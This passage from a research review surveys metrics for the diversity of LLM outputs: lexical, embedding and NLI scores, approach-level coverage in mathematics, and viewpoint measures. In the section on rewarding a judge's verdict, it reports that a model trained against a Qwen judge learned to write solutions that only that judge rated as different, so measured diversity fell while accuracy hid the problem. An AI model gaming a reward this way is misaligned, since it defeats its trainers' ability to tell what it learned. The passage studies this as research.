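Distinct-n ranks first on temperature and last on content. Its figure in the last column is near zero because of how the researchers chose the sets, so only the other rows of that column are findings. Embedding distance does as well as before when wording is matched, but the human raters stay about 0.1 ahead of it on all three tasks. Their 0.77 is also closer to perfect than it looks, because the content test has only two levels and even a score that separated them without error would have a correlation of about 0.87.

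Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, since people detect its effect less well than distinct-n does. High temperatures also produce nonsense, which raises distinct-n as much as a new idea would. At a temperature of 1.1, one ending to a story about a house fire was "It turned out to be a mechanic". In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but poorly written, so the researchers told the raters to ignore quality. Without that instruction, human ratings may disagree with a metric simply because raters mark down poor writing.

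### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

Post-training changes wording, content and quality all at once. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They used 15 tasks and drew 16 answers per prompt. All 13 checkpoints come from one base model with 7 billion parameters, through three lines of training:

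- Think learns from the written reasoning of two other models. The researchers removed the reasoning from its outputs and scored only the final answers.
- Instruct learns from a broader mix of sources and answers directly.
- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the scores for story writing. RL-Zero has six variants, and the one here received rewards for mathematics.

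| Score | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| NLI diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The base model is the least diverse of the four by EAD and close to the most diverse by the other scores. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the post-trained models express the same content in more varied words. Another possible cause is repetition within each story. EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 stories, so a base model that keeps repeating a passage will score low even if its stories have nothing in common. The post-trained models may score higher because they no longer do this. Measuring repetition within each story separately would show how much of the difference in EAD it explains.

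Mean pairwise distance may mostly reflect the stories' openings, since the stories averaged about 700 words and embedding models often cut off long texts.

The NLI score compares each sentence of one story with the sentence in the same position in another. In this version, 1 means that entailments and contradictions balance, and higher values mean that contradictions outweigh entailments. Unrelated sentences therefore score about 1. Two stories with the same plot can reach 1.12 if their details conflict, such as when one opens at dawn and the other at midnight.

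NLI diversity is also hard to interpret on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. Mean pairwise distance fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in both Think and Instruct, while NLI diversity fell from 1.09 to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the contradictions that remain in Think's answers reflect different stances or incoherence.

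Wrong answers can raise the NLI score too. When the researchers stopped the Think model from reasoning before it answered school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 93% to 75% and NLI diversity rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but mean pairwise distance barely changed (0.051 to 0.052). Two solutions that end in different numbers can contradict each other even if their embeddings are nearly the same.

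Even two scores that use the same vectors can disagree. On general instructions, mean pairwise distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.15 in Think, but the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. A hypothetical set of 16 answers shows how this can happen. If the answers form two groups of eight identical texts, with a distance of 0.6 between the groups, their mean pairwise distance is 0.32 and their Vendi score is 1.84. If each answer is instead 0.146 from every other, the mean distance is less than half as large, but the Vendi score rises to 2.16 because many small differences add up.

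### Filtering out wrong answers

Quality-filtered diversity covers only outputs that are correct or pass a quality threshold. Suppose three models each answer a mathematics problem ten times. Two answers have distance 0 if they use the same method or make the same mistake, and distance 1 otherwise.

| Model | Its ten answers | All answers | Correct answers only | Correct and different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
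| A | Four correct by one method, six unrelated mistakes | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Five correct by each of two methods | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| C | Two correct by different methods, one mistake made eight times | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The first two score columns give the mean pairwise distance before and after removing the wrong answers. Removing them completely reverses the ranking. The last column gives the share of all 45 pairs in which both answers are correct and use different methods. Model C does best on the middle score because its only two correct answers happen to differ, but someone who sampled from it would mostly get the same mistake. Model B does best on the last score and is more useful to someone who wants several good answers.

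The Olmo study reports a reversal of this kind on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Across all answers, an RL-Zero model with extra training on code had a mean pairwise distance of 0.439, compared with 0.093 for Instruct. Among correct answers, the distance was 0.071 for the RL-Zero model and 0.091 for Instruct.

### Does preference tuning reduce diversity?

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama models and their post-trained versions with a score that combines diversity and quality. The researchers wrote 108 programming prompts that describe a function's input but not its purpose, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as equivalent if they return the same output on every test input.

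For 100 story prompts, an LLM judge scores each story's quality $V$ and each pair's similarity, both from 0 to 1. The distance between two stories is

$$d(g,g') = V(g)\times V(g')\times\bigl(1-\text{similarity}(g,g')\bigr).$$

They call the average over pairs effective semantic diversity. The table compares models fine-tuned on examples with preference-tuned models, which here include models trained with reinforcement learning. The numbers are effect sizes, so +1 means the preference-tuned models scored one standard deviation higher.

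| Score | Programs | Valid programs only | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | – | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | −1.31 | +1.54 |
| Wording (EAD) | −0.83 | −0.05 | +1.48 |
| Program structure | −1.30 | −0.32 | – |
| Embedding or judge, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −1.39 | −2.39 |

Preference tuning raised effective semantic diversity because more of the generated programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, diversity fell because more of them were equivalent. The same can happen with stories when a measure multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each. If average quality rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while the difference falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.063 to 0.256.

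The program score's validity test is lenient, since a function that just returns its first input would pass. The pairwise formula, as printed, also counts a working program and a crashing one as different. A set of sixteen copies of one working program and sixteen crashing programs would therefore score 0.52, although it contains only one distinct working program.

These results mostly agree with the Olmo study when the same kinds of score and task are compared, even though post-training made meaning less varied in that study. In both studies, wording became more varied in stories and less varied in programs. In the Olmo study, EAD on HumanEval fell from 0.57 in the base model to 0.46 in Think and 0.55 in Instruct. An earlier workshop abstract by Shypula and colleagues reported less varied wording without limiting the claim to programs. Scores that ignore quality fell in both studies, and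 so did diversity among the programs that passed.

Only effective semantic diversity rose, and the Olmo figures would probably give a similar result. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the base model was correct 19% of the time, with a mean distance of 0.196 among correct answers. The Think model was correct 44% of the time, with a distance of 0.064. If every problem were equally hard, two random answers would both be correct with probability 0.04 for the base model and 0.19 for Think. Multiplying these by the distances gives 0.007 and 0.012, so Think scores higher. This is only a rough check because it assumes equal difficulty.

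The studies differ in other ways too. HumanEval specifies what each function must do, so all correct programs give the same outputs and would have no diversity by Shypula and colleagues' definition. Both studies use EAD to correct for length, but one computes it over pairs of outputs and the other over all 16 together. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results, because tasks with outputs of similar length have very different diversity. But they average those lengths over all 13 checkpoints, so the comparison can't show whether a checkpoint's score changed because its output length changed.

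### Lost errors and real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how much of the lost diversity came from giving fewer wrong answers. On school mathematics, mean pairwise distance fell by 0.121 from the base model to Think across all answers and by 0.085 among correct answers. Dividing the second drop by the first suggests that 70% of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from fewer errors.

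The percentages in the paper's text are lower than those its table implies for the final Think and Instruct models. They may be averages over a different set of checkpoints.

| Task | Real narrowing, from the text | Real narrowing, from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | Under 10% | 10% (Instruct) |

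The choice between the text's figures and the table's matters most for MBPP. The loss comes mostly from removing errors if the text is right, and mostly from real narrowing if the table is. The HumanEval figure is the least certain because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

The comparison may also understate real narrowing. Each model's filtered score includes only the problems it solved at least twice in 16 attempts, so the base model's score covers fewer and probably easier problems than Think's. Easy problems often have one obvious solution, which would make the base model look less diverse than it is. Using only problems that both models solved at least twice would remove this bias.

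### Correlations between kinds of diversity

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, scored six models on five tasks, from continuing Wikipedia text to writing stories. Each model gave one output for each of 10,000 inputs per task, so the scores measure diversity across prompts. The researchers used three kinds of score:

- Lexical diversity is distinct-n, averaged over single words, pairs and triples. To limit the effect of length, they drew 40,000 n-grams at random for each n.
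- Syntactic diversity is the average distance between sentences' grammatical trees, which show how the words depend on one another.
- Semantic diversity is the mean pairwise distance between sentence embeddings.

They describe the correlations between the three as relatively low. A developer who reports only one of the three will therefore miss changes in the other two. Their results on preference tuning also differ from those of an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, and they attribute this to the different tasks.

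The correlation between two metrics can depend heavily on the task. Across the 13 Olmo checkpoints, EAD and mean pairwise distance have a Spearman correlation of −0.87 on stories but +0.65 on XSum, a set of news summaries, with the same number of answers in both cases. The checkpoints are not independent, since the base and RL-Zero models form one cluster and the Think and Instruct models another, so each correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two clusters. Even so, a correlation from one task is a poor guide to whether one metric can replace another on a different task.

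### Choosing the difference that matters for a task

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding which differences matter before measuring them. It sorts prompts into eight categories.

| Task | Example | Difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
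| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as genre or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view |

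Two proofs of a theorem should reach the same conclusion but can use different methods. Two poems with the same theme, tone and structure are alike in the ways that matter, even if they share few words.

To test the scheme, 22 annotators judged whether the answers in 105 pairs written by GPT-4o were the same or different. The pairs covered every category except problems with one solution, which the annotators lacked the mathematical training to judge. Half the annotators marked whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half used the definition for the category. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to apply standards much like the definitions without being told to.

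The next table compares automatic scores with the first group's verdicts. Jain and colleagues gave three LLM judges the definition for each prompt's category.

| Measure | All pairs | One correct answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
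| Judges with definitions | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

The judges' lead over embedding distance comes partly from the statistic. The human verdicts have only two values, so a continuous score can't exceed about 0.87 even if it separates the pairs perfectly, while a judge that answers "same" or "different" can reach 1. The limit is lower when few pairs differ. If only two of the 15 pairs with one correct answer had differed, embedding distance could have scored at most 0.59. On creative writing, embedding distance scored higher than two of the three judges.

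The test pairs also favoured the judges, because two of the three methods for producing them involved prompting GPT-4o to vary its answers in the ways listed in the definitions. Answers that differ in other ways, such as jokes that use different kinds of humour, would be a harder test.

Jain and colleagues use the same categories to make answers more varied. A model first classifies the prompt, then receives an instruction specifying the kind of difference to aim for. They report that this increased diversity where users want it and left answers consistent elsewhere. They also argue that the usual trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both in the same way for every task. The method depends on correct classification, because a model that classifies a factual history question as a matter of opinion will be instructed to offer different views on a settled fact.

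## Measuring diversity of reasoning

Approach-level diversity is variation in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, treat two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, their setup of the problem, or their viewpoint. For example, one solution might use algebra and the other geometry, one might define a new function while the other substitutes directly, or one might put a figure on coordinates while the other reasons from its angles.

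Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe two strategies for a competition problem about coloured cubes. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers eight cubes high. How many different towers are possible? Here are three short solutions:

- A: "Every tower leaves out one cube. Leaving out a red cube gives 280 towers, a blue cube 420, and a green cube 560. The total is 1,260."
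- B: "Split the count by which colour goes unused: 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260."
- C: "Every tower leaves out one cube. Putting that cube on top gives an arrangement of all nine cubes. The total is 1,260."

A and B use the same approach, adding up three cases. C matches each tower with one arrangement of nine cubes, so a single formula gives the answer. But A shares more of its wording with C than with B. By the word distance used for the street answers, A is 0.65 from C and 0.82 from B.

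### Equations, steps and syntax trees

Some metrics ignore ordinary prose to measure the reasoning more directly. Distinct equations, for example, is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. If two solutions contain five equations each and share three, the score is 7/10. Differences in notation can still raise the score. In a triangle problem that Lee and colleagues reproduce, some solutions call two lengths 5x and 4x and others call them 5k and 4k. "5x + 4x = 9" and "5k + 4k = 9" count as different equations unless the program allows for renamed variables.

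Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, compare solutions step by step:

1. A language model summarises each solution as three to five steps, describing the method and leaving out the specific numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each step into a vector.
3. For each step of the solution with fewer steps, find the cosine distance to the closest step of the other solution.
4. Average these distances.

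For step summaries $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$, with $m \le n$, the score is

$$\text{RPD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j d(a_i, b_j).$$

A more detailed retelling of the same solution has an RPD close to 0, because every step of the short version has a match in the long one. However, averaging can hide a decisive difference. If two solutions share their first two steps and differ only in the crucial third, distances of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60 give an RPD of just 0.23. The score can also depend on which solution comes first if both have the same number of steps.

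Ju and colleagues tested RPD on 100 problems. They used each method to select the two solutions it scored as most different, and a language model judged whether the two used different strategies.

| Method of choosing the pair | Judged different |
|---|---|
| Random | 27% |
| Embeddings of the full solutions | 40% |
| A language model's choice | 44% |
| Embeddings of the summaries | 48% |
| RPD | 53% |

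Summarising the solutions first accounts for most of the gain over full-text embeddings. Matching individual steps adds only five problems out of 100. The judge accepted fairly small differences. In a separate check, Ju and colleagues found that for 58% of their candidate problems, all the solutions used the same strategy, which should limit success to about 42%. RPD could exceed that limit because the judge was prompted to look for differences within a shared overall strategy when comparing pairs.

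Ju and colleagues had no reference answers for these problems, so their filter checked only that each solution reached a clear final answer. One of their two published examples asks for the largest $a$ for which $ax = x^3 + 1$ has a real solution, but there is no largest $a$ because the equation has a real solution for every $a$. Wrong solutions can look like new strategies, so *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of programmers working with and without a language model, excluded incorrect programs from its diversity scores.

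RPD did help to choose training data. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on different sets of 300 solutions and measured the share of the hardest problems in a test set that it solved within 16 attempts. Three random solutions to each of 100 problems gave 77.2%, about the same as one solution to each of 300 problems (77.4%). Choosing both the problems and the solutions by RPD gave 79.3%. Choosing only the problems by RPD gave 78.4%, and choosing only the solutions gave 77.4%, so finding problems that allow several strategies seems to matter more than choosing among their solutions.

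For code, the usual proxy is the syntax tree, which shows how a program's statements and expressions nest. *TIDE* (2026) measures the distance between two programs by the lowest-weight series of insertions, deletions and renamings that turns one tree into the other. *AuPair* (2025) instead counts the different subtrees in a model's corrections to faulty programs, and Shypula and colleagues count subtrees of height four. These scores leave out programs with syntax errors, which have no syntax tree.

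A syntax tree ignores spacing and comments but doesn't identify the algorithm. Rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop changes the tree but not the algorithm. A small change to the tree can also change the algorithm. For example, a program that searches a maze can switch from exploring all nearby squares first to following one path as far as possible just by taking the next square from the other end of a list. *Code Roulette* (2025) similarly warns that programs with different structures may produce identical outputs, while programs with similar structures may behave differently.

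### Checking approaches against human labels

To test such metrics, Lee and colleagues collected human judgements of 80 pairs of correct solutions, four from each of 20 competition problems. Seventeen people with degrees in engineering-related fields labelled the pairs as the same approach or different approaches, with two people judging each pair. The two labels matched for 64 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16.

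Half the pairs were meant to share an approach, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Agreement was 91% on algebra but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability. People therefore apply the definition fairly consistently to algebra, but much less consistently to the other two subjects.

Lee and colleagues then prompted GPT-5.2 to make the same decisions. It matched the final human labels on 85% of the pairs. It made 12 errors, two on the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed and ten on the 16 disputed pairs. GPT-5.2 is therefore reliable on clear cases but often differs from the researchers' decisions on difficult ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also matched 85% of the labels.

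For larger tests, the judge takes all the solutions to a problem that reach the correct final answer and sorts them into groups. With early prompts, the judge separated solutions over notation and extra checking steps, so the final prompt tells it to merge groups when in doubt. These solutions can still contain errors. In the published triangle example, two of the six solutions put the right angle at the wrong corner, but they never use that claim and still get the right length.

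Measuring approach-level diversity also requires problems that allow more than one approach. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each problem, then had a smaller model try to carry them out. They kept a problem if at least three approaches led to a correct answer and the judge considered them distinct. Their evaluation set contains 469 such problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. About a third of the MATH training problems passed the filter, compared with 49% of the harder OlympiadBench and under 1% of GSM8K, a dataset of school problems. On most school problems, a lack of different approaches is therefore weak evidence about the model's diversity.

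### Why the usual metrics fail

Lee and colleagues identify two causes of disagreement between the human labels and ordinary metrics. One is shared setup text. Most solutions restate the question, define the same quantities and present the answer in the same way. For example, A and C both begin by noting the unused cube. To measure this overlap, the researchers took each word in a solution, found the share of correct solutions that contained it, and averaged the shares. The median across problems was 61%. On problems above the median, both 2-gram distance and embedding distance were much worse at recognising different approaches.

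The other cause is paraphrase. When the researchers reworded solutions or rewrote an equation such as $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$, pairs with the same approach ended up farther apart than pairs with different approaches. Changing the layout as well made little further difference. The researchers reworded only the same-approach pairs, so the result shows that wording can outweigh approach, but not how often this happens when all solutions vary in style.

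Lee and colleagues also tested whether metrics can detect one additional approach. They compared pairs of four-solution sets in which one set contained exactly one more approach than the other, and checked how often each metric gave the set with more approaches the higher score. Self-BLEU, 2-gram distance, embedding distance, distinct equations and RPD all did well when comparing one approach with two, but much worse when comparing two with three or three with four.

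Part of this decline results from how the comparison is set up. The table shows the mean pairwise distance that a perfect metric would give if it assigned 0 to pairs of solutions with the same approach and 1 to all other pairs.

| Approaches compared | Less diverse set | More diverse set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and two | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two and three | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Three and four | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

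After the first comparison, even a perfect metric has only a quarter of the original difference to detect, so the same noise from wording causes more errors. But the metrics also made many mistakes on single pairs of solutions, where this effect doesn't arise. Embedding distance did worst on these pairs, and RPD did no better than 2-gram distance despite using a language model to summarise every solution.

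### Expected coverage

Once a judge has grouped the solutions, the simplest score is the number of groups. Lee and colleagues use expected coverage, the average number of approaches that appear among $N$ correct solutions. If approach $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a model's correct solutions, it is missing from all $N$ with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so

$$\text{cov@}N = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

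Suppose a model uses one approach 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. In 16 solutions, the common approach is almost certain to appear, and the rare one appears with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 0.81. Expected coverage is therefore about 1.8 approaches, compared with about 2.0 if the model used both equally often.

These scores are close even though the balance is very different, with effective numbers of 1.38 and 2. With 16 samples, expected coverage mostly measures variety, and a smaller $N$ gives more weight to balance. For $N = 2$, the scores would be 1.18 and 1.50. In practice, Lee and colleagues collect up to 64 attempts per problem and calculate the expected number of approaches in a random 16 of the correct ones, which is the same idea as rarefaction.

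### What diversity rewards preserve

Lee and colleagues used this measure to track Qwen2.5-3B through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers. Three other versions also rewarded diversity, based on embeddings, on low n-gram overlap with other solutions, or on equations that other solutions did not contain. The table gives cov@16 on 150 problems.

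| Training | GPT-5.2 judge, first run | GPT-5.2 judge, mean of three runs | Claude judge, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | – | 2.13 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| With embedding reward | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| With textual reward | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| With equation reward | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.71 |

The drop from the base model appears in every column, but the differences between the trained models are less reliable. In the first run, the textual reward gave much lower coverage than ordinary training (1.52 against 1.79). Over three runs, however, the gap was within the normal variation between runs, and with Claude as the judge, there was almost no gap. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, all three diversity rewards gave lower coverage than ordinary training (1.51 to 1.57, against 1.76), but this was a single run.

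The evaluation problems come from the same MATH training set as the problems used in reinforcement learning. If the two sets of problems overlap, the model may have lost some coverage by learning one solution to each problem it trained on, and coverage might fall less on new problems.

The textual reward made the wording of solutions more varied, but 80.6% of the increase in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 came from pairs that shared an approach. Most of the extra reward therefore came without a change in strategy, much as the 4-gram reward in the DARLING experiments encouraged irrelevant additions. This doesn't show that textual distances grew more within approaches than between them, because if 80% of pairs share an approach and all distances grow equally, 80% of the increase will come from those pairs. The results for equations are clearer, since their variety rose sharply among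 solutions with the same approach and changed little among sets that mixed two approaches.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also bases its reward on embeddings, but it divides a fixed reward among the correct solutions rather than adding a bonus. Each solution's share depends on how much it adds to the volume the embeddings span. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.9%, eight points above a standard method. This result is good evidence of higher accuracy but weaker evidence of varied strategies, because the embeddings come from MiniLM, which cuts off long texts, and the solutions can run to 8,192 tokens.

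### Rewarding a judge's verdict

An alternative is to base the reward on how a judge groups the solutions by approach. Lee and colleagues tried this with a Qwen model as the judge, because using GPT-5.2 throughout training would have cost too much. In one version, a correct solution in a group of size $n$ received a diversity reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight correct solutions would earn a total of 2.8 if they all used one approach and 4 if they were split evenly between two. The other two versions changed how quickly the reward fell as a group grew.

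| Training | Cov@16, Qwen judge | Cov@16, GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Judge reward, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Judge reward, $1/n$ | 1.71 | 1.49 |

GPT-5.2 found more approaches than Qwen before training with the judge reward, but fewer afterward. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge judged different. Accuracy on OlympiadBench was slightly higher than with ordinary training, so neither accuracy nor the Qwen score would have revealed the problem.

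The reward did not work well even when coverage was measured with Qwen, the same judge used for the reward. Coverage stayed below the base model's and close to that of ordinary training. The experiment tested only one model size and judged groups of at most eight solutions during training, so a better judge or larger groups might give a different result. It still shows that a judge's agreement with human labels on existing solutions is not enough to make it a safe training reward.

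### Gains from using several approaches

Lee and colleagues also tested whether using several approaches helps a model solve problems. For each problem, they had a model write 16 solutions using one, two or four of the approaches from their earlier filter. They chose the approaches at random, so a single solution was, on average, equally likely to be correct in all three conditions.

The table compares one approach with four. Majority voting takes the most common answer, best-of-16 takes the solution that a separate scoring model rates highest, and pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

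| Model | Majority voting | Best-of-16 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% → 64.9% | 67.0% → 72.7% | 81.7% → 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% → 57.4% | 46.5% → 54.9% | 69.3% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% → 71.6% | 72.6% → 78.8% | 83.9% → 89.2% |

Mixing approaches helps because attempts that use the same approach tend to fail together. Suppose only one of four approaches works on a problem, and it succeeds in 40% of attempts. If all 16 attempts use one randomly chosen approach, the model has a 25% chance of solving the problem at least once. If each approach gets four attempts, the chance is 87%.

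The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini generated the approaches itself. Majority voting rose from 67.4% to 69.8%, and the gain for best-of-16 was not statistically significant. The model also has to be able to carry out an approach. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one model to give three different approaches and another to present one approach in three formats. On problems whose alternative approaches the original model could execute, the first model was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems where the original model could not, the difference was only 3.5 points and could be due to chance.

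### Comparing models with human solutions

A count of approaches doesn't show which ones a model misses, so Yang and colleagues compared models with people, using solutions from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community for competition mathematics. They sorted these solutions, which covered 80 problems, into 217 strategy families, about 2.7 per problem. They then prompted each of four models once per problem, asking for several solutions that used distinct strategies.

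| Model | Valid strategies | AoPS strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 (69%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 (46%) |

When asked for one solution, all four models answered at least 95% of the problems correctly. A model can therefore be highly accurate yet produce a limited range of strategies. Together the models found 175 of the 217 human strategies, including 36 of 37 in algebra but only 38 of 53 in geometry. They also produced 50 valid strategies that were not in the AoPS collection. Repeating the request twice on 20 of the problems yielded more strategies, but even Gemini found only 39 of 55 human strategies over three runs.

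The human collection combines the work of many people, while each model had to list its strategies in one response. The result doesn't show that an individual mathematician would find more strategies than Gemini. The models may also have seen AoPS solutions during training, which would make them look better at finding known strategies than they are.

The counts also depend on how people define a strategy family. In the cube problem, one can count all colourings of eight cubes and subtract those that use too many of one colour. Yang and colleagues group this with solution A because both divide the problem into cases. But Ju and colleagues' prompts for their judges list direct casework and counting by subtraction as different strategies. Two language models did most of the sorting for Yang and colleagues, and people settled disagreements. In a sample of cases where the two models agreed, human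 coders chose the same family as the models 85% of the time.

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) collected 7,623 programming contest problems with human solutions in C++. On 100 pairs of programs, it compared two automatic metrics with the combined verdict of six LLM judges. Embeddings scored a pair the judges considered different as more diverse than a pair they considered similar 71% of the time. Graphs of how a program's steps depend on one another did so 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training an embedding model on judges' verdicts raised its agreement on a separate test from 69% to 73%. The paper then used this model to compute Vendi scores.

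Human solutions to the 1,000 test problems had an average Vendi score of 14.3. The most diverse of 24 models scored 4.8, even though each model made 50 attempts per problem and the median number of human solutions was 25. Pooling all 24 models raised the score only to 6.7. Gemma 4 31B alone reached 8.8 when it was shown its earlier programs and had to write a different one each time. On the 412 problems where it could be compared with humans at 25 solutions each, it achieved 70.5% of the human score.

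Some of this gap may come from programming style. A score of 14.3 would mean a surprisingly high number of wholly different algorithms for a typical contest problem, but the Vendi score also adds up small differences. Human solutions come from many programmers with their own habits, and an embedding that agrees with judges only 73% of the time probably picks up some of those habits. The judges could group a sample of the human and model programs by algorithm to help separate style from strategy.

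### What written solutions may hide

All of these measures use the text or code that a model writes, which may not show how the model reached its answer. Different explanations could come from the same internal computation, and similar explanations could come from different computations. None of these studies compares the written strategy with the computation inside the model.

Diversity is also harder to measure in models that reason at length before answering, because a model might try three methods and present only the one that worked. Scores based on final answers, like those in the Olmo 3 study, would miss the other two. Scoring the full reasoning would include them, but requires deciding whether abandoned attempts count. Lee and colleagues' judge puts each solution in exactly one group, so it can't record that a solution used several methods.

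Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check and many methods have established names. It is less clear what would count as the same approach in a medical diagnosis or a business plan, and nobody can filter for correct answers when experts disagree on what is correct. The reinforcement learning experiments by Lee and colleagues also used models with at most 7 billion parameters.

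## Measuring diversity of viewpoints

When people disagree about a question, such as whether a city should close a street to cars, a measure has to show which views a set of answers contains. Two answers on the same topic can differ in stance (the side they take) or in the reasons they give. The street answers from earlier gave no reasons, so here they are with some added:

- A: "The city should close the street to cars, because shops gain from people on foot."
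- B: "Banning vehicles from that road is the right move, because the air would be cleaner."
- C: "The city should not close the street to cars, because shops lose customers who drive."

| Pair | Stance | Subject of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Same | Different |
| A and C | Opposite | Same |
| B and C | Opposite | Different |

A score based on stance puts A and B closest together, while one based on subject matter puts A and C closest. A pollster needs the first, and someone collecting arguments for a briefing needs the second. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that users, evaluators and affected communities should decide which differences count.

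### Scores that miss the stance

Embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation, and they can also place longer texts from opposed camps close together. Kim, Mau and Vesey (2025), in *Perspective Dial*, collected posts by football fans and opinion pieces on the 2024 US election. They measured how similar held-out texts were to each camp's texts, then retrained the embedding model to pull texts from the same camp together and push texts from opposed camps apart.

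| Held-out texts | Own camp, before | Opposed camp, before | Own camp, after | Opposed camp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Madrid fans | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Barcelona fans | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Left-leaning | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Right-leaning | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Before retraining, three of the four groups were about equally close to both camps. Retraining separated the football fans, but it moved the left-leaning election texts closer to the right-leaning camp than to their own. Kim and colleagues suggest that more training texts would help. The method also needs labelled examples for each new topic, and in this study the researchers assigned the labels based on their own reading of the texts.

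Wording scores can miss changes in opinion too. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason through a question from several people's points of view. One of their training rewards averages eight features of wording and sentence structure, such as vocabulary, distinct n-grams and sentence length. Because their questions were multiple choice, they also counted opinions separately, as the number of different options that appeared in a model's output.

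The table shows results on survey questions about world affairs. The wording scores are averages over four models, while the paper gives only one option count for each kind of training.

| Training | Different options | Wording score |
|---|---|---|
| None, with extended reasoning | 1.00 | 84.3 |
| Fine-tuning on several roles | 1.91 | 82.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for accuracy | 1.73 | 88.7 |
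| Fine-tuning, then rewards for accuracy and wording | 2.07 | 90.7 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of opinions while the wording score fell slightly. Rewarding accuracy then raised the wording score but reduced the number of opinions. Three students' ratings of the outputs' diversity closely matched the wording score, so a score's agreement with general human ratings doesn't show that it measures diversity of opinion.

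NLI diversity looks for contradictions directly, but a contradiction can be a sign of incoherence instead of a different stance.

### Extracting opinions before measuring

Yao takes each response apart before measuring its diversity:

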